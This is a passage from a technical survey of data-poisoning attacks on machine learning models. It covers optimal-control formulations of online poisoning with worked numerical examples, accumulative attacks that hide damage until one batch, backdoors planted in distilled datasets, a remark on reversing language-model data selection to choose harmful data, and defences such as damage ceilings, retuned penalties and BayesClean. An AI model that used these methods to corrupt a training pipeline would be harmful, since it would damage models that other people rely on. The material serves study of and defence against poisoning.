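*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* applies the threshold to attacks on single images. For each image and wrong label, its method takes one gradient step from the clean model, just large enough to produce that label, and computes the new model's threshold. The paper compares the labels that were hardest and easiest to induce with gradient matching in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The harder label had the higher average threshold in eight classes, although individual values varied widely. All the averages were below 0.4%,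 yet attacks with 1% poison still often failed, including in 43% of trials for the hardest plane label. The threshold helps rank targets by difficulty, but exceeding it does not ensure success.

A zero gradient is also the wrong test if training stops early, because the learner may then keep parameters at which training would never have settled. Sosnin and colleagues avoid this problem by computing intervals that follow the training steps. To see how tight these intervals were, they altered training examples at every step to push selected parameters in chosen directions, then compared the resulting paths with the intervals.

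*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) gives the attacker similar access. The attacker knows the model's current weights and the learner's update rule, and can supply new poison during training. The method starts from attacks that send a learner false gradients, and searches for data that would produce similar gradients. The researchers expected the two kinds of attack to be much closer in power once both had the same access. Such an attacker can correct the model's course at every update, so it does not need one fixed data set that keeps the model at the target.

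## Poisoning a stream of data as optimal control

An attacker who can supply poison during training has to choose what to supply at every update. Attackers have this opportunity when the learner never stops training, as with a recommendation system that updates its model after each purchase. An attacker who alters each data point before it reaches the learner can watch how the model changes and adjust the next point, but has to make each change without seeing later data.

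Control theorists study problems of this kind, in which someone steers a system over time at the lowest cost. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, translates poisoning into their terms:

| Term | Meaning in poisoning |
|---|---|
| State | The model's current parameters, θₜ |
| Control input | The change uₜ that the attacker makes to the clean point zₜ |
| Dynamics | The learner's update rule, θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ + uₜ) |
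| Running cost | A cost gₜ at every step, such as the size of the change |
| Terminal cost | A cost g_T for the final model, such as minus its clean loss |
| Horizon | The number of updates, T |

The attacker's problem is:

minimize g_T(θ_T) + the sum of gₜ(θₜ, uₜ) from t = 0 to T − 1

subject to θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ + uₜ) at every step

An attacker who knows all the data can solve this for a fixed list of changes. Otherwise, the attacker needs a policy that minimizes the expected total cost. A policy is a rule that picks uₜ from the current model and the point that has just arrived. If the stream has no end, the attacker usually discounts later costs by a factor γ per step.

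Batch poisoning is the one-step case, T = 1, where the control input is the whole training set and the dynamics are the whole training procedure. With the attacker's effort as the running cost and the attacker's risk as the terminal cost, the control problem is the bilevel program that Mei and Zhu used for training-set attacks. Zhu warns that control theorists have paid little attention to one-step problems, so a batch attacker may find few methods in control theory.

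### An attack in two steps

Suppose a learner estimates an average by moving halfway toward each new value:

wₜ₊₁ = ½wₜ + ½(zₜ + uₜ)

The estimate starts at 0 and both clean values are 0. The attacker wants it to be exactly 1 after two steps, and the cost is u₀² + u₁². Applying the rule twice gives

w₂ = ¼u₀ + ½u₁

The first change has half the effect of an equal second change because the second update halves it. The attack with the smallest sum of squared changes makes each change proportional to its effect per unit, which gives changes of 0.8 and 1.6 and a sum of 0.64 + 2.56 = 3.2. Acting only at the last step requires a change of 2, which gives a sum of 4. If the attacker has to make the same change at both steps, as when a learner goes through a fixed data set twice, each change is 1.33 and the sum is 3.56.

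### Ways to solve the problem

Dynamic programming starts from the last step. From any w₁, the attacker needs u₁ = 2 − w₁, at a cost of (2 − w₁)². The attacker should therefore choose the first change, u₀, to minimize u₀² + (2 − ½u₀)², which again gives u₀ = 0.8. This method gives a policy, but it requires computing the remaining cost for every state the model might reach. With ten values per parameter, a model with 58 parameters has 10⁵⁸ states.

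Pontryagin's principle instead gives conditions along a single path. It assigns each state a co-state pₜ, which measures how much the remaining cost changes if the state shifts slightly. In the example, the conditions are pₜ = ½pₜ₊₁ and uₜ = −¼pₜ₊₁. The second change must therefore be twice the first, and requiring w₂ = 1 gives changes of 0.8 and 1.6. The co-state follows the same backward recursion as reverse-mode differentiation through training, with an extra term at each step if the running cost depends on the model. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a path that satisfies them may not be the best one.

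Model predictive control handles unknown future data by planning ahead, carrying out only the first step, and then planning again. Suppose the clean values vary randomly around 0. The attacker plans as if they will be 0 and makes a first change of 0.8, but the second clean value turns out to be 0.5. Under the new plan, the second change is only 1.1, and the squared changes add up to 1.85. If the attacker had kept to the old plan, the result would have overshot to 1.25. An attacker who knew the future would have chosen changes of 0.6 and 1.2, whose squares add up to 1.80.

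An attacker using reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error on simulated streams. The attacker does not need a formula for the update rule, but must be able to observe many updates.

A greedy attacker considers only the current step. In the example, the target matters only at the end, so this attacker does nothing at first and then incurs a penalty of 4.

### Planning compared with greed

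The greedy method came from sequential machine teaching, in which a teacher chooses examples one at a time for a learner that updates after each one. Liu, Dai and colleagues introduced this setting in *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), aiming for fast convergence instead of a small training set. Their greedy teacher picks the example that brings the model closest to its target in one step.

Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, looked for the shortest possible sequence. Their learner was a linear regression trained by gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, and the teacher could use labels between −1 and 1 and feature vectors no longer than 1. In the most extreme test, the sequence found by optimal control had 346 examples, while the greedy one had 10,581. The cause is that one example can shorten a long weight vector quickly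 but can add only about 0.005 to its squared length. The greedy teacher rushes toward the target, ends up with a vector that is too short, and has to lengthen it in tiny steps. (The published table lists a start of length 8 and a target of length 16. Growing that much would take more than 38,000 steps, so the two are probably swapped.)

Lessard and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of small steps, some optimal path stays in a plane containing the start and the target, however many features there are. This makes the search much easier, but the result is specific to this learner. Their method also gives a fixed sequence instead of a policy, so small numerical errors accumulate when the teacher uses it.

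An attacker on a real stream also does not know what data will come next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume the attacker knows the update rule, the initial model and all past data, but not the distribution of future data. The attacker estimates this distribution from past points and plans the attack using future data simulated from that estimate.

Their first test used a clustering method that keeps two centers and moves both toward each new point, with the nearer center moving more. The data came from two groups around −1 and 1, and the centers started at −2 and 2. The attacker wanted them at −3 and 3, the opposite direction from where the data would take them. These are the discounted total costs after 500 points:

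| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Model predictive control | 1,265 |
| Knows the future | 1,256 |

The planners made large changes early to bring the centers near their targets, then small ones to hold them there. The greedy attacker never made the large early changes. Not knowing the future data made the planners' results less than 1% worse, but this is an easy case because the data come from a fixed distribution and the model has only two parameters.

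Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tests on real data, five with this kind of clustering and five with logistic regression. Model predictive control matched the attacker who knew the future in all seven tests where it could plan 80 steps ahead. In the other three, it could plan only 20 steps ahead within the time allowed, and reinforcement learning outperformed it. The greedy attacker did barely better than no attack in all ten tests.

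They also bound the extra cost of not knowing the distribution. If the estimated and true distributions differ by ε in total absolute probability, and no single step costs more than M, the extra cost is at most

γMε/(1 − γ)²

With the paper's discount factor of γ = 0.99, this bound is 9,900Mε. The total cost of any attack is at most 100M, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. Even for a stream drawn from only 100 distinct points, the theorem guarantees that accuracy only after about 1.4 million observations. The experiments, in which the planners had 1,000 points in advance, are much better evidence that not knowing the future data hinders an attacker only slightly.

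### Where in the stream to attack

Many attackers can alter only some of the points and have to choose which. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies an attacker who knows the whole stream in advance and can change at most K points. The attacker tries to maximize the damage to the final classifier in the semi-online setting, and the total damage to every classifier along the way in the fully online setting.

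They compute the gradient for every point in one backward pass through the updates and compare three ways of choosing which positions in the stream to change. The incremental attack repeatedly changes the point with the largest gradient. The interval attack tries blocks of K consecutive points. The teach-and-reinforce attack uses part of the budget at the start and spreads the rest evenly over the stream.

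On streams of 400 examples, including handwritten digits and the Spambase emails, the first two attacks were generally strongest when only the final classifier mattered. Teach-and-reinforce was generally strongest when every classifier along the stream mattered. The best of these attacks beat an ordinary batch attack placed at random positions in the stream.

The best positions to attack depended on the learner's step size. When only the final classifier mattered, attackers concentrated on the end of the stream if the step size was constant or shrank slowly, and on the beginning if it shrank fast. In the two-step example, if the learner moves halfway toward the first value but only a tenth of the way toward the second, then w₂ = 0.45u₀ + 0.1u₁, so the first change affects the result more than the second.

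Learners whose step size shrinks quickly were also the most vulnerable, probably because a few early points largely determine the model. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the classifiers from the second half of the stream so far, but did not test this. A follow-up, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), rates a defence as weak if a simple attack can reach the attacker's target model within a few points, and as strong if no attack of any length can reach it.

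### A threshold in attack strength

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, let the attacker change only labels. A "teacher" supplies the correct labels and a "student" learns from them. The attacker moves each label a fraction *a* of the way toward the label that a target model would give. The attacker tries to minimize ½*ca*² plus half the squared distance between the student and the target, where *c* sets the penalty for changing labels. In the paper, the attack strength is 1/*c*.

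For a linear student that receives large batches, the long-run result is easy to derive. The student settles a fraction a of the way from the correct model to the target. Taking that whole distance as 1, the attacker minimizes

½ca² + ½(1 − a)²

and so chooses a = 1/(1 + c). If the target always gives the opposite label, the student's weights are 1 − 2a times the correct ones. They shrink smoothly as the attack gets stronger, and change sign when a passes ½, at c = 1. At that point accuracy falls from 100% to 0. The jump comes from measuring accuracy, since the model itself changes gradually.

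Smaller batches help a greedy attacker, who can then fit the change to each example. At c = 1, the average student moves 50% of the way to the target with very large batches, 55% with batches of ten and 75% with single examples. But an attacker who can alter only a tenth of each large batch needs about ten times the attack strength to cross the threshold. Most poisoning studies assume control of a few percent of the data, which makes the threshold less worrying.

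Margiotta and colleagues found a similar collapse in accuracy on real images. They used a logistic regression and a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, and the last layers of two larger networks for photographs of cats and dogs.

Margiotta and colleagues' greedy attacks did almost as well as attacks with full knowledge of the future, which seems to contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues. The two groups probably use "greedy" differently. A change to the data affects the model only after the next update, and its effect then lasts for many steps. Margiotta and colleagues multiply the next step's damage by a weight that they calibrate on past data, and for the linear student the right weight is roughly the number of steps a change lasts. In the clustering test, with a step size of 0.01, an effect lasts for about 100 steps, but the greedy attacker counted it once. An attacker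 can therefore replace much of the planning with one well-chosen weight, at least when the goal is to hold a model in one place.

### Damage that arrives late

A greedy attack lowers accuracy gradually, which gives the learner time to notice and stop training. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that keeps accuracy steady until the end. The attacker makes small changes to the data over many updates, so that the model still learns but becomes sensitive to a specific later batch. Training on that batch then sharply lowers the model's accuracy in a single update.

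They tested this on a ResNet-18 that had already trained on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes through the data. An ordinary poisoned batch of 100 images lowered its accuracy from 83.4% to 72.1%. After 1,000 preparatory updates, accuracy was still 82.1%, but one clean batch then lowered it to 27.7%. The preparation used every image in two passes through the data, so the attacker controlled less than 5% of everything the model had seen but all of the recent data. They measured accuracy right after the last update, and further clean training might repair much of the damage.

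Pang and colleagues' attack has a long-term goal but avoids solving the full control problem. At each step, they use the current model as a stand-in for the final one and choose the changes by gradient.

### Limits on any online attacker

Researchers have recently used the control formulation for defence. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, compute a ceiling on the average damage from any attacker who sees every update and adapts. Choose any function q of the model, and find a number B such that

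damage at θ + expected q(next θ) − q(θ) ≤ B

for every model θ and every permitted poisoned point. When this inequality is added up over a long stream, the q terms cancel except for the first and last, so the average damage is at most B.

For the learner that moves halfway toward each value, suppose the attacker chooses every value, each between −1 and 1, and damage is w². With q = 2w², the left side is −½w² + wz + ½z², which is never more than 1. An attacker who always sends 1 reaches an average damage of exactly 1, so the ceiling is tight in this case.

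Bose and colleagues calculate such ceilings for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, with the attacker controlling between 1% and 5% of the points. On three image datasets, all the attacks they tried stayed below the ceilings. They also use the ceilings to choose step sizes and penalties, including for a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers. They leave deep networks to future work.

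Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study learners that train on a sequence of tasks, with a penalty for moving away from the previous model. They prove that if the attacker can shift the data in a fixed share of the tasks, even slightly, there are cases where no choice of penalty ensures convergence, because the learner cannot distinguish these shifts from real changes in the data. Convergence is possible if the attacker can add only limited noise that averages out to zero, or can poison only a fixed number of tasks, however severely. For the latter case, they propose comparing consecutive updates and rejecting suspicious tasks.

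*Online AutoML* (2026) tests defences for streaming classifiers in networks of connected devices, but only against simpler attacks that flip labels or inject noise. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still lists online and accumulative attacks as subjects for future research.

### When the control view is worth its cost

Planning helps when early changes have lasting effects, when the attacker needs to hide damage until later, or when the direct route to a target is slow. It also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours on a 12-core processor for attacks on 300 points with at most 30 features. Margiotta and colleagues could not compute the attack with full knowledge of the future even for a two-layer network, and their reinforcement learning attacker could observe only the network's last layer. A calibrated greedy attack is more practical for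 larger models.

With enough shortcuts, Pontryagin's conditions can be applied to larger models. In *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024) used them to choose helpful training data for models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They solved the conditions on a small model over short stretches of training, then trained another model to predict the resulting scores for the full data. An attacker could reverse the goal and choose harmful data, but the resulting data set would be fixed, so the attacker couldn't react during training.

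The control view also assumes that costs add up over the steps and that the learner follows a known update rule. If the learner collects points and shuffles them before training, the attacker no longer controls their order. An attacker who has the wrong step size can also miss the target. If the learner in the two-step example moves 40% of the way toward each value instead of 50%, the planned changes of 0.8 and 1.6 bring it to only 0.83 instead of 1. An attacker who can see the model after the first update can work out the true step size and reach 1 with a second change of 2.02. The total cost is then 4.72, close to the 4.60 for an attacker who knew the step size from the start.

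That correction requires access to the model during training, which outsiders often lack. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) considers a more realistic attacker, who cannot see the current parameters of a model that updates on every query. The attacker submits poisoned queries to worsen the model's answers to other users.

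## The same mathematics in hyperparameter tuning and dataset distillation

Several methods for computing hypergradients came from hyperparameter optimization, the task of choosing settings that training does not adjust, such as the penalty or the step size. The learner trains with some settings, measures the loss on validation data, and changes the settings to lower that loss. This is also a bilevel program, as are dataset distillation, which builds a small synthetic training set, and data selection, which picks useful examples from a large pool.

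| Problem | What the outer problem chooses | What it optimizes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Features, and sometimes labels, of some training points | Raises the loss on clean data | The poison budget, the feasible set, the remaining clean data, and a final training run that the attacker does not control |
| Hyperparameter optimization | Training settings | Lowers the validation loss | The cost of training, and overfitting to the validation set |
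| Dataset distillation | Every synthetic training example | Lowers the loss on the original data | The size of the synthetic set, and its dependence on the starting weights |
| Data selection | How often each real example appears | Lowers the loss on a target task | The examples in the pool, and counts that must be whole numbers |

### One calculation for several problems

The implicit gradient has the same form in each case, −Mᵀv, where v solves Hv = g. Only M changes, because it describes how the training gradient varies with the quantity the outer problem chooses. For a ridge penalty λ, M is the parameter vector θ, since the penalty adds λθ to the training gradient. For the weight of a training example, M is the gradient of the loss on that example.

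In the small example with the poisoned point at x = 1 and a penalty of 1, H is 6 and g is −0.5, so v is −0.083. This one number gives four derivatives of the clean loss:

| Quantity to change | M | Derivative of the clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned feature x | 2 | 0.167 |
| Penalty λ | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| Weight of the poisoned point | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| Weight of one clean point | −0.5 | −0.042 |

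An attacker would use the first row to move the poisoned point outward, while a learner would use the other rows to lower the penalty and shift weight from the poisoned point to the clean points.

Data poisoning, hyperparameter tuning and dataset distillation also share failures. A truncated hypergradient can give a wrong estimate of the effect of changing a regularization penalty or a poisoned pixel, and optimizing many numbers against a small validation set can overfit it in either case. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* reports that hypergradients through standard network training were often infinite, which is a problem whichever variables the outer problem optimizes.

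The unrolled gradient can tune the step size, but the implicit gradient cannot, because the minimum of the training loss does not depend on the step size. In the same paper, 50 updates to the step sizes of a CIFAR-10 classifier matched the best of more than 1,000 schedules from a grid search. The researchers still advise against using hypergradients for a few well-studied settings, partly because a grid search can run on many machines at once.

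### Data selection at larger scale

The paper's data-selection tests used much larger models than its poisoning test. A training set contains each example a whole number of times, so the target loss has no derivative with respect to that count. The method instead gives every example an extra weight at one training step, sets it to zero, and takes the derivative with respect to that weight. It adds a copy of an example if extra weight would lower the target loss, and removes one if extra weight would raise it. Each update changes only a random share of the counts.

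They tried this on DataComp-small, a competition in which entrants choose training data for a fixed model of images and text. Their selection beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten random selection. They also selected data for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, to follow instructions. Training on all 270,679 examples gave an accuracy of 41.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 35.2% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Training on only the selected data gave 42.5% and 36.7%, compared with 41.8% and 35.2% for LESS, an earlier selection method.

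The gains on Gemma-2B are small, and the search showed signs of overfitting because it had only a handful of target examples. Fine-tuning also changed only a small set of added weights. Still, the hypergradients were accurate enough to be useful in models far larger than the image classifiers in poisoning studies. The small scale of those studies may therefore be due more to the computation needed for repeated training than to a limit of the gradient. Poisoning is more demanding, though, because an attacker has to adjust thousands of pixel values in every image, while choosing whether to add or remove an example needs only the sign of one derivative.

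### Dataset distillation

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, asked how few synthetic images could replace a full training set. Their basic method repeats three steps:

1. Take a network's starting weights and train for one step on the synthetic images.
2. Measure the resulting network's loss on real training images.
3. Differentiate through the training step, and change the synthetic pixels and the step size to lower that loss.

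They kept the labels fixed, as many poisoning attacks do. Later versions of the method used several training steps, each with its own synthetic images, and went through the whole sequence more than once. With ten synthetic images, one per digit, a network with known starting weights went from 12.9% to 93.8% accuracy on handwritten digits. These are the results with 100 images:

| Training data | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
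|---|---|---|
| Full training set | about 99% | about 80% |
| Distilled images, known starting weights | 96.6% | 54.0% |
| Distilled images, random starting weights | 79.5% | 36.8% |
| Randomly chosen real images, random starting weights | 68.6% | 21.3% |

The distilled images were much less useful when the starting weights were unknown. On the digits, training on them gave 79.5% accuracy, while a nearest-neighbour classifier with 100 cluster centers as its training data reached 92.2%.

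A linear model shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose it has D weights and takes one step of size η on m synthetic examples, with features X and labels y. The new weights are

θ₁ = (I − (η/m)XᵀX)θ₀ + (η/m)Xᵀy

The result is independent of the starting weights θ₀ only if the matrix in brackets is zero, which requires at least D synthetic examples, or 784 for images of 28 × 28 pixels. With fewer, the distiller has to rely on starting weights that behave alike. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over many random starts, as *MetaPoison* later did for poisoning.

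They also used the method to attack a single class, rather than indiscriminately. They optimized a batch of images so that one training step would make an accurate classifier mistake one class for another while still recognizing the rest. They optimized the images using 2,000 trained networks and tested them on others. On CIFAR-10 the attack worked much better than real images with wrong labels, but on the digits it only matched some of these simpler attacks. The batch contained no clean data, and the researchers measured the damage right after the step, so the test does not show whether the damage would survive further clean training. *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) cites this work as showing that distillation can make poisoning attacks more effective.

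Many later distillation methods avoid differentiating through a long training run. Gradient matching adjusts the synthetic images until they produce nearly the same training gradient as real ones. Geiping and colleagues used a similar method for targeted poisoning. Trajectory matching compares the parameters reached by training on the synthetic and real sets, and distribution matching compares the images' features. Kernel methods replace the network with a model whose trained solution can be written as a formula.

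Attackers can also target distilled data sets. *Dark Distillation* (2025) alters a finished distilled set, without access to the original data, to plant a backdoor in models trained on it.

### What an attacker cannot borrow

A distiller supplies the whole training set, while an ordinary attacker has to outweigh the clean data in it. In the earlier teaching example, adding 100 clean points raised the label needed on a single point from 4 to 104. Someone who tampers with a distilled set does not have this problem, because the learner has no other data.

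Someone who distills a dataset can publish the starting weights and step sizes along with the images. Someone who selects data or tunes a penalty usually runs the final training too. An attacker, however, has to guess how the learner will train, and a wrong guess weakens the attack.

A poor local optimum in dataset distillation somewhat lowers the accuracy of models trained on the distilled images, but the images are still usable. In a worst-case poisoning test, a poor local optimum makes the model look safer than it is, because the test has missed stronger attacks.

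### Poisoning a learner who retunes

Hyperparameter optimization and poisoning meet when the learner adjusts its settings during an attack. Most attacks hold the penalty fixed, however much poison they add. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, put both choices in the outer problem:

learner: minimize L(V, θ̂) over λ

attacker: maximize A(θ̂) over P in F

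subject to θ̂ ∈ arg min over θ of the training loss with poison P and penalty λ

They call this a multiobjective bilevel program, because two objectives share the outer level. V is a small validation set that the learner knows to be clean. For an indiscriminate attack in the worst case, the attacker knows V too and maximizes the loss on it, so A is the same as L(V, θ̂) and the outer problem becomes

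min over λ of max over P in F of L(V, θ̂)

The search trains a model, computes the hypergradients for the poison P and the penalty λ by reverse-mode differentiation, and then adjusts P to raise the validation loss and λ to lower it. At best it finds a saddle point, where neither the attacker nor the learner can gain by a small change. In the min-max problem as written, the learner chooses λ before seeing the poison. A learner who tunes λ afterwards can do at least as well, so the loss at the exact solution would be an upper bound on that learner's validation loss, but a local search does not guarantee one.

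The earlier example, in which a word appears in no clean training email, shows the effect retuning can have. The attacker adds one email with label −1 that contains only this word, in an amount s between 0 and 1. The validation email has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and label 1. Training gives w₁ = 4/(4 + λ) and w₂ = −s/(s² + λ).

| Penalty λ | Loss without poison | Worst s | Loss with the worst poison |
|---|---|---|---|
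| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.1 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 1 | 0.222 |
| 100 | 0.462 | 1 | 0.472 |

On clean data, the best penalty is close to zero. Under attack, λ = 2 and s = 1 are best responses to each other. An analyst who kept the penalty at 0.01 would estimate a loss more than 50 times that of a learner who retunes. A very large penalty leaves the attack with almost no effect, but only because the model is already poor.

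Retuning does not always increase the penalty. In the original small example with the poisoned point at x = 3, the trained weight is 1/(13 + λ), so the learner does best with no penalty. This fits Koh and colleagues' finding that strong regularization can make poisoning worse.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regressions and small networks on three pairs of image classes: zeros and eights, trousers and pullovers, and planes and frogs. The networks had 25,393 parameters for the first two pairs and 198,785 for the third. Each training set had 5,000 images, and the attacker replaced up to 1,750 (35%) of them. The clean validation set had 500 or 1,000 images.

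The experiments compared the learned penalty with no penalty and with a large fixed one, for both ridge (L2) penalties and L1 penalties, which add up the absolute values of the weights. The large L2 penalties ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 for logistic regression and from 100 to 500 for the networks. The large L1 penalties ranged from 25 to 100 for logistic regression and from 10 to 50 for the networks.

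Without a penalty, the attack raised the test error substantially. For logistic regression, a penalty chosen on clean data did not prevent this. Large penalties limited the damage but raised the error on clean data. Retuning the penalty avoided most of this trade-off, since the error was low without an attack and rose only moderately under heavy poisoning. L1 and L2 penalties gave similar protection, and regularization helped the networks more than it helped logistic regression. The learned penalty grew with the amount of poison and then levelled off. When each layer of a network had its own penalty, the penalties in later layers usually rose faster, which suggests that the attack changed these layers most.

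In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern for logistic regression with L2 penalties.

These results are good evidence that experiments with a fixed penalty overstate the damage to a learner with trusted data. Without such data, the learner would have to choose the penalty by cross-validation on the poisoned set, where every split may contain poison. More trusted data does not always help, because the worst-case attacker can use it too. With a learned penalty, a larger validation set raised the error on the digits and clothes and lowered it on the photographs. The attacker's search may also have been less effective when the penalty was retuned, which would make retuning look more protective than it is.

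### Damage and detectability

An attacker can also have two objectives of their own. In their 2026 study of regression, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had the attacker maximize

α · (validation loss) − (1 − α) · (risk of detection)

At α = 1 only damage matters, and a smaller α makes the attack stealthier. The method rescales the two terms so that neither dominates because of its scale. The risk term is the product of the poisoned points' losses under two copies of the clean model, one shifted up and one shifted down by the typical error σ. For a single point at a vertical distance r from the clean regression line, the risk is ¼(r² − σ²)². This is zero when r equals σ, so the stealthiest point has the same error as a typical clean point.

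The attacks targeted linear regressions on loan rates, heart disease, house prices and energy use, with poison making up as much as 45% of the training set. Stealthier attacks did less damage to undefended models but were harder to filter out. At α = 0.1, most of the defences tested left the model less accurate than no defence did. One reason is that many defences discard the points with the largest errors. Once enough poison has shifted the regression line, clean points can have larger errors than poisoned ones. The requirement that several defences discard 40% of the data may also have contributed, since that is far too much when there is little poison.

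Their own defence, BayesClean, uses a Bayesian regression that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. It discards training points that lie too far from their predictions relative to this margin, which widens when the poisoned and clean data are inconsistent. BayesClean needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the amount of poison. It did better than most other defences when poison made up more than 20–30% of the training set, even against stealthy attacks, but its advantage was smaller at lower levels. The attacks targeted an undefended model, so an attacker who knew BayesClean's rule could include it in the risk term and might do more damage.
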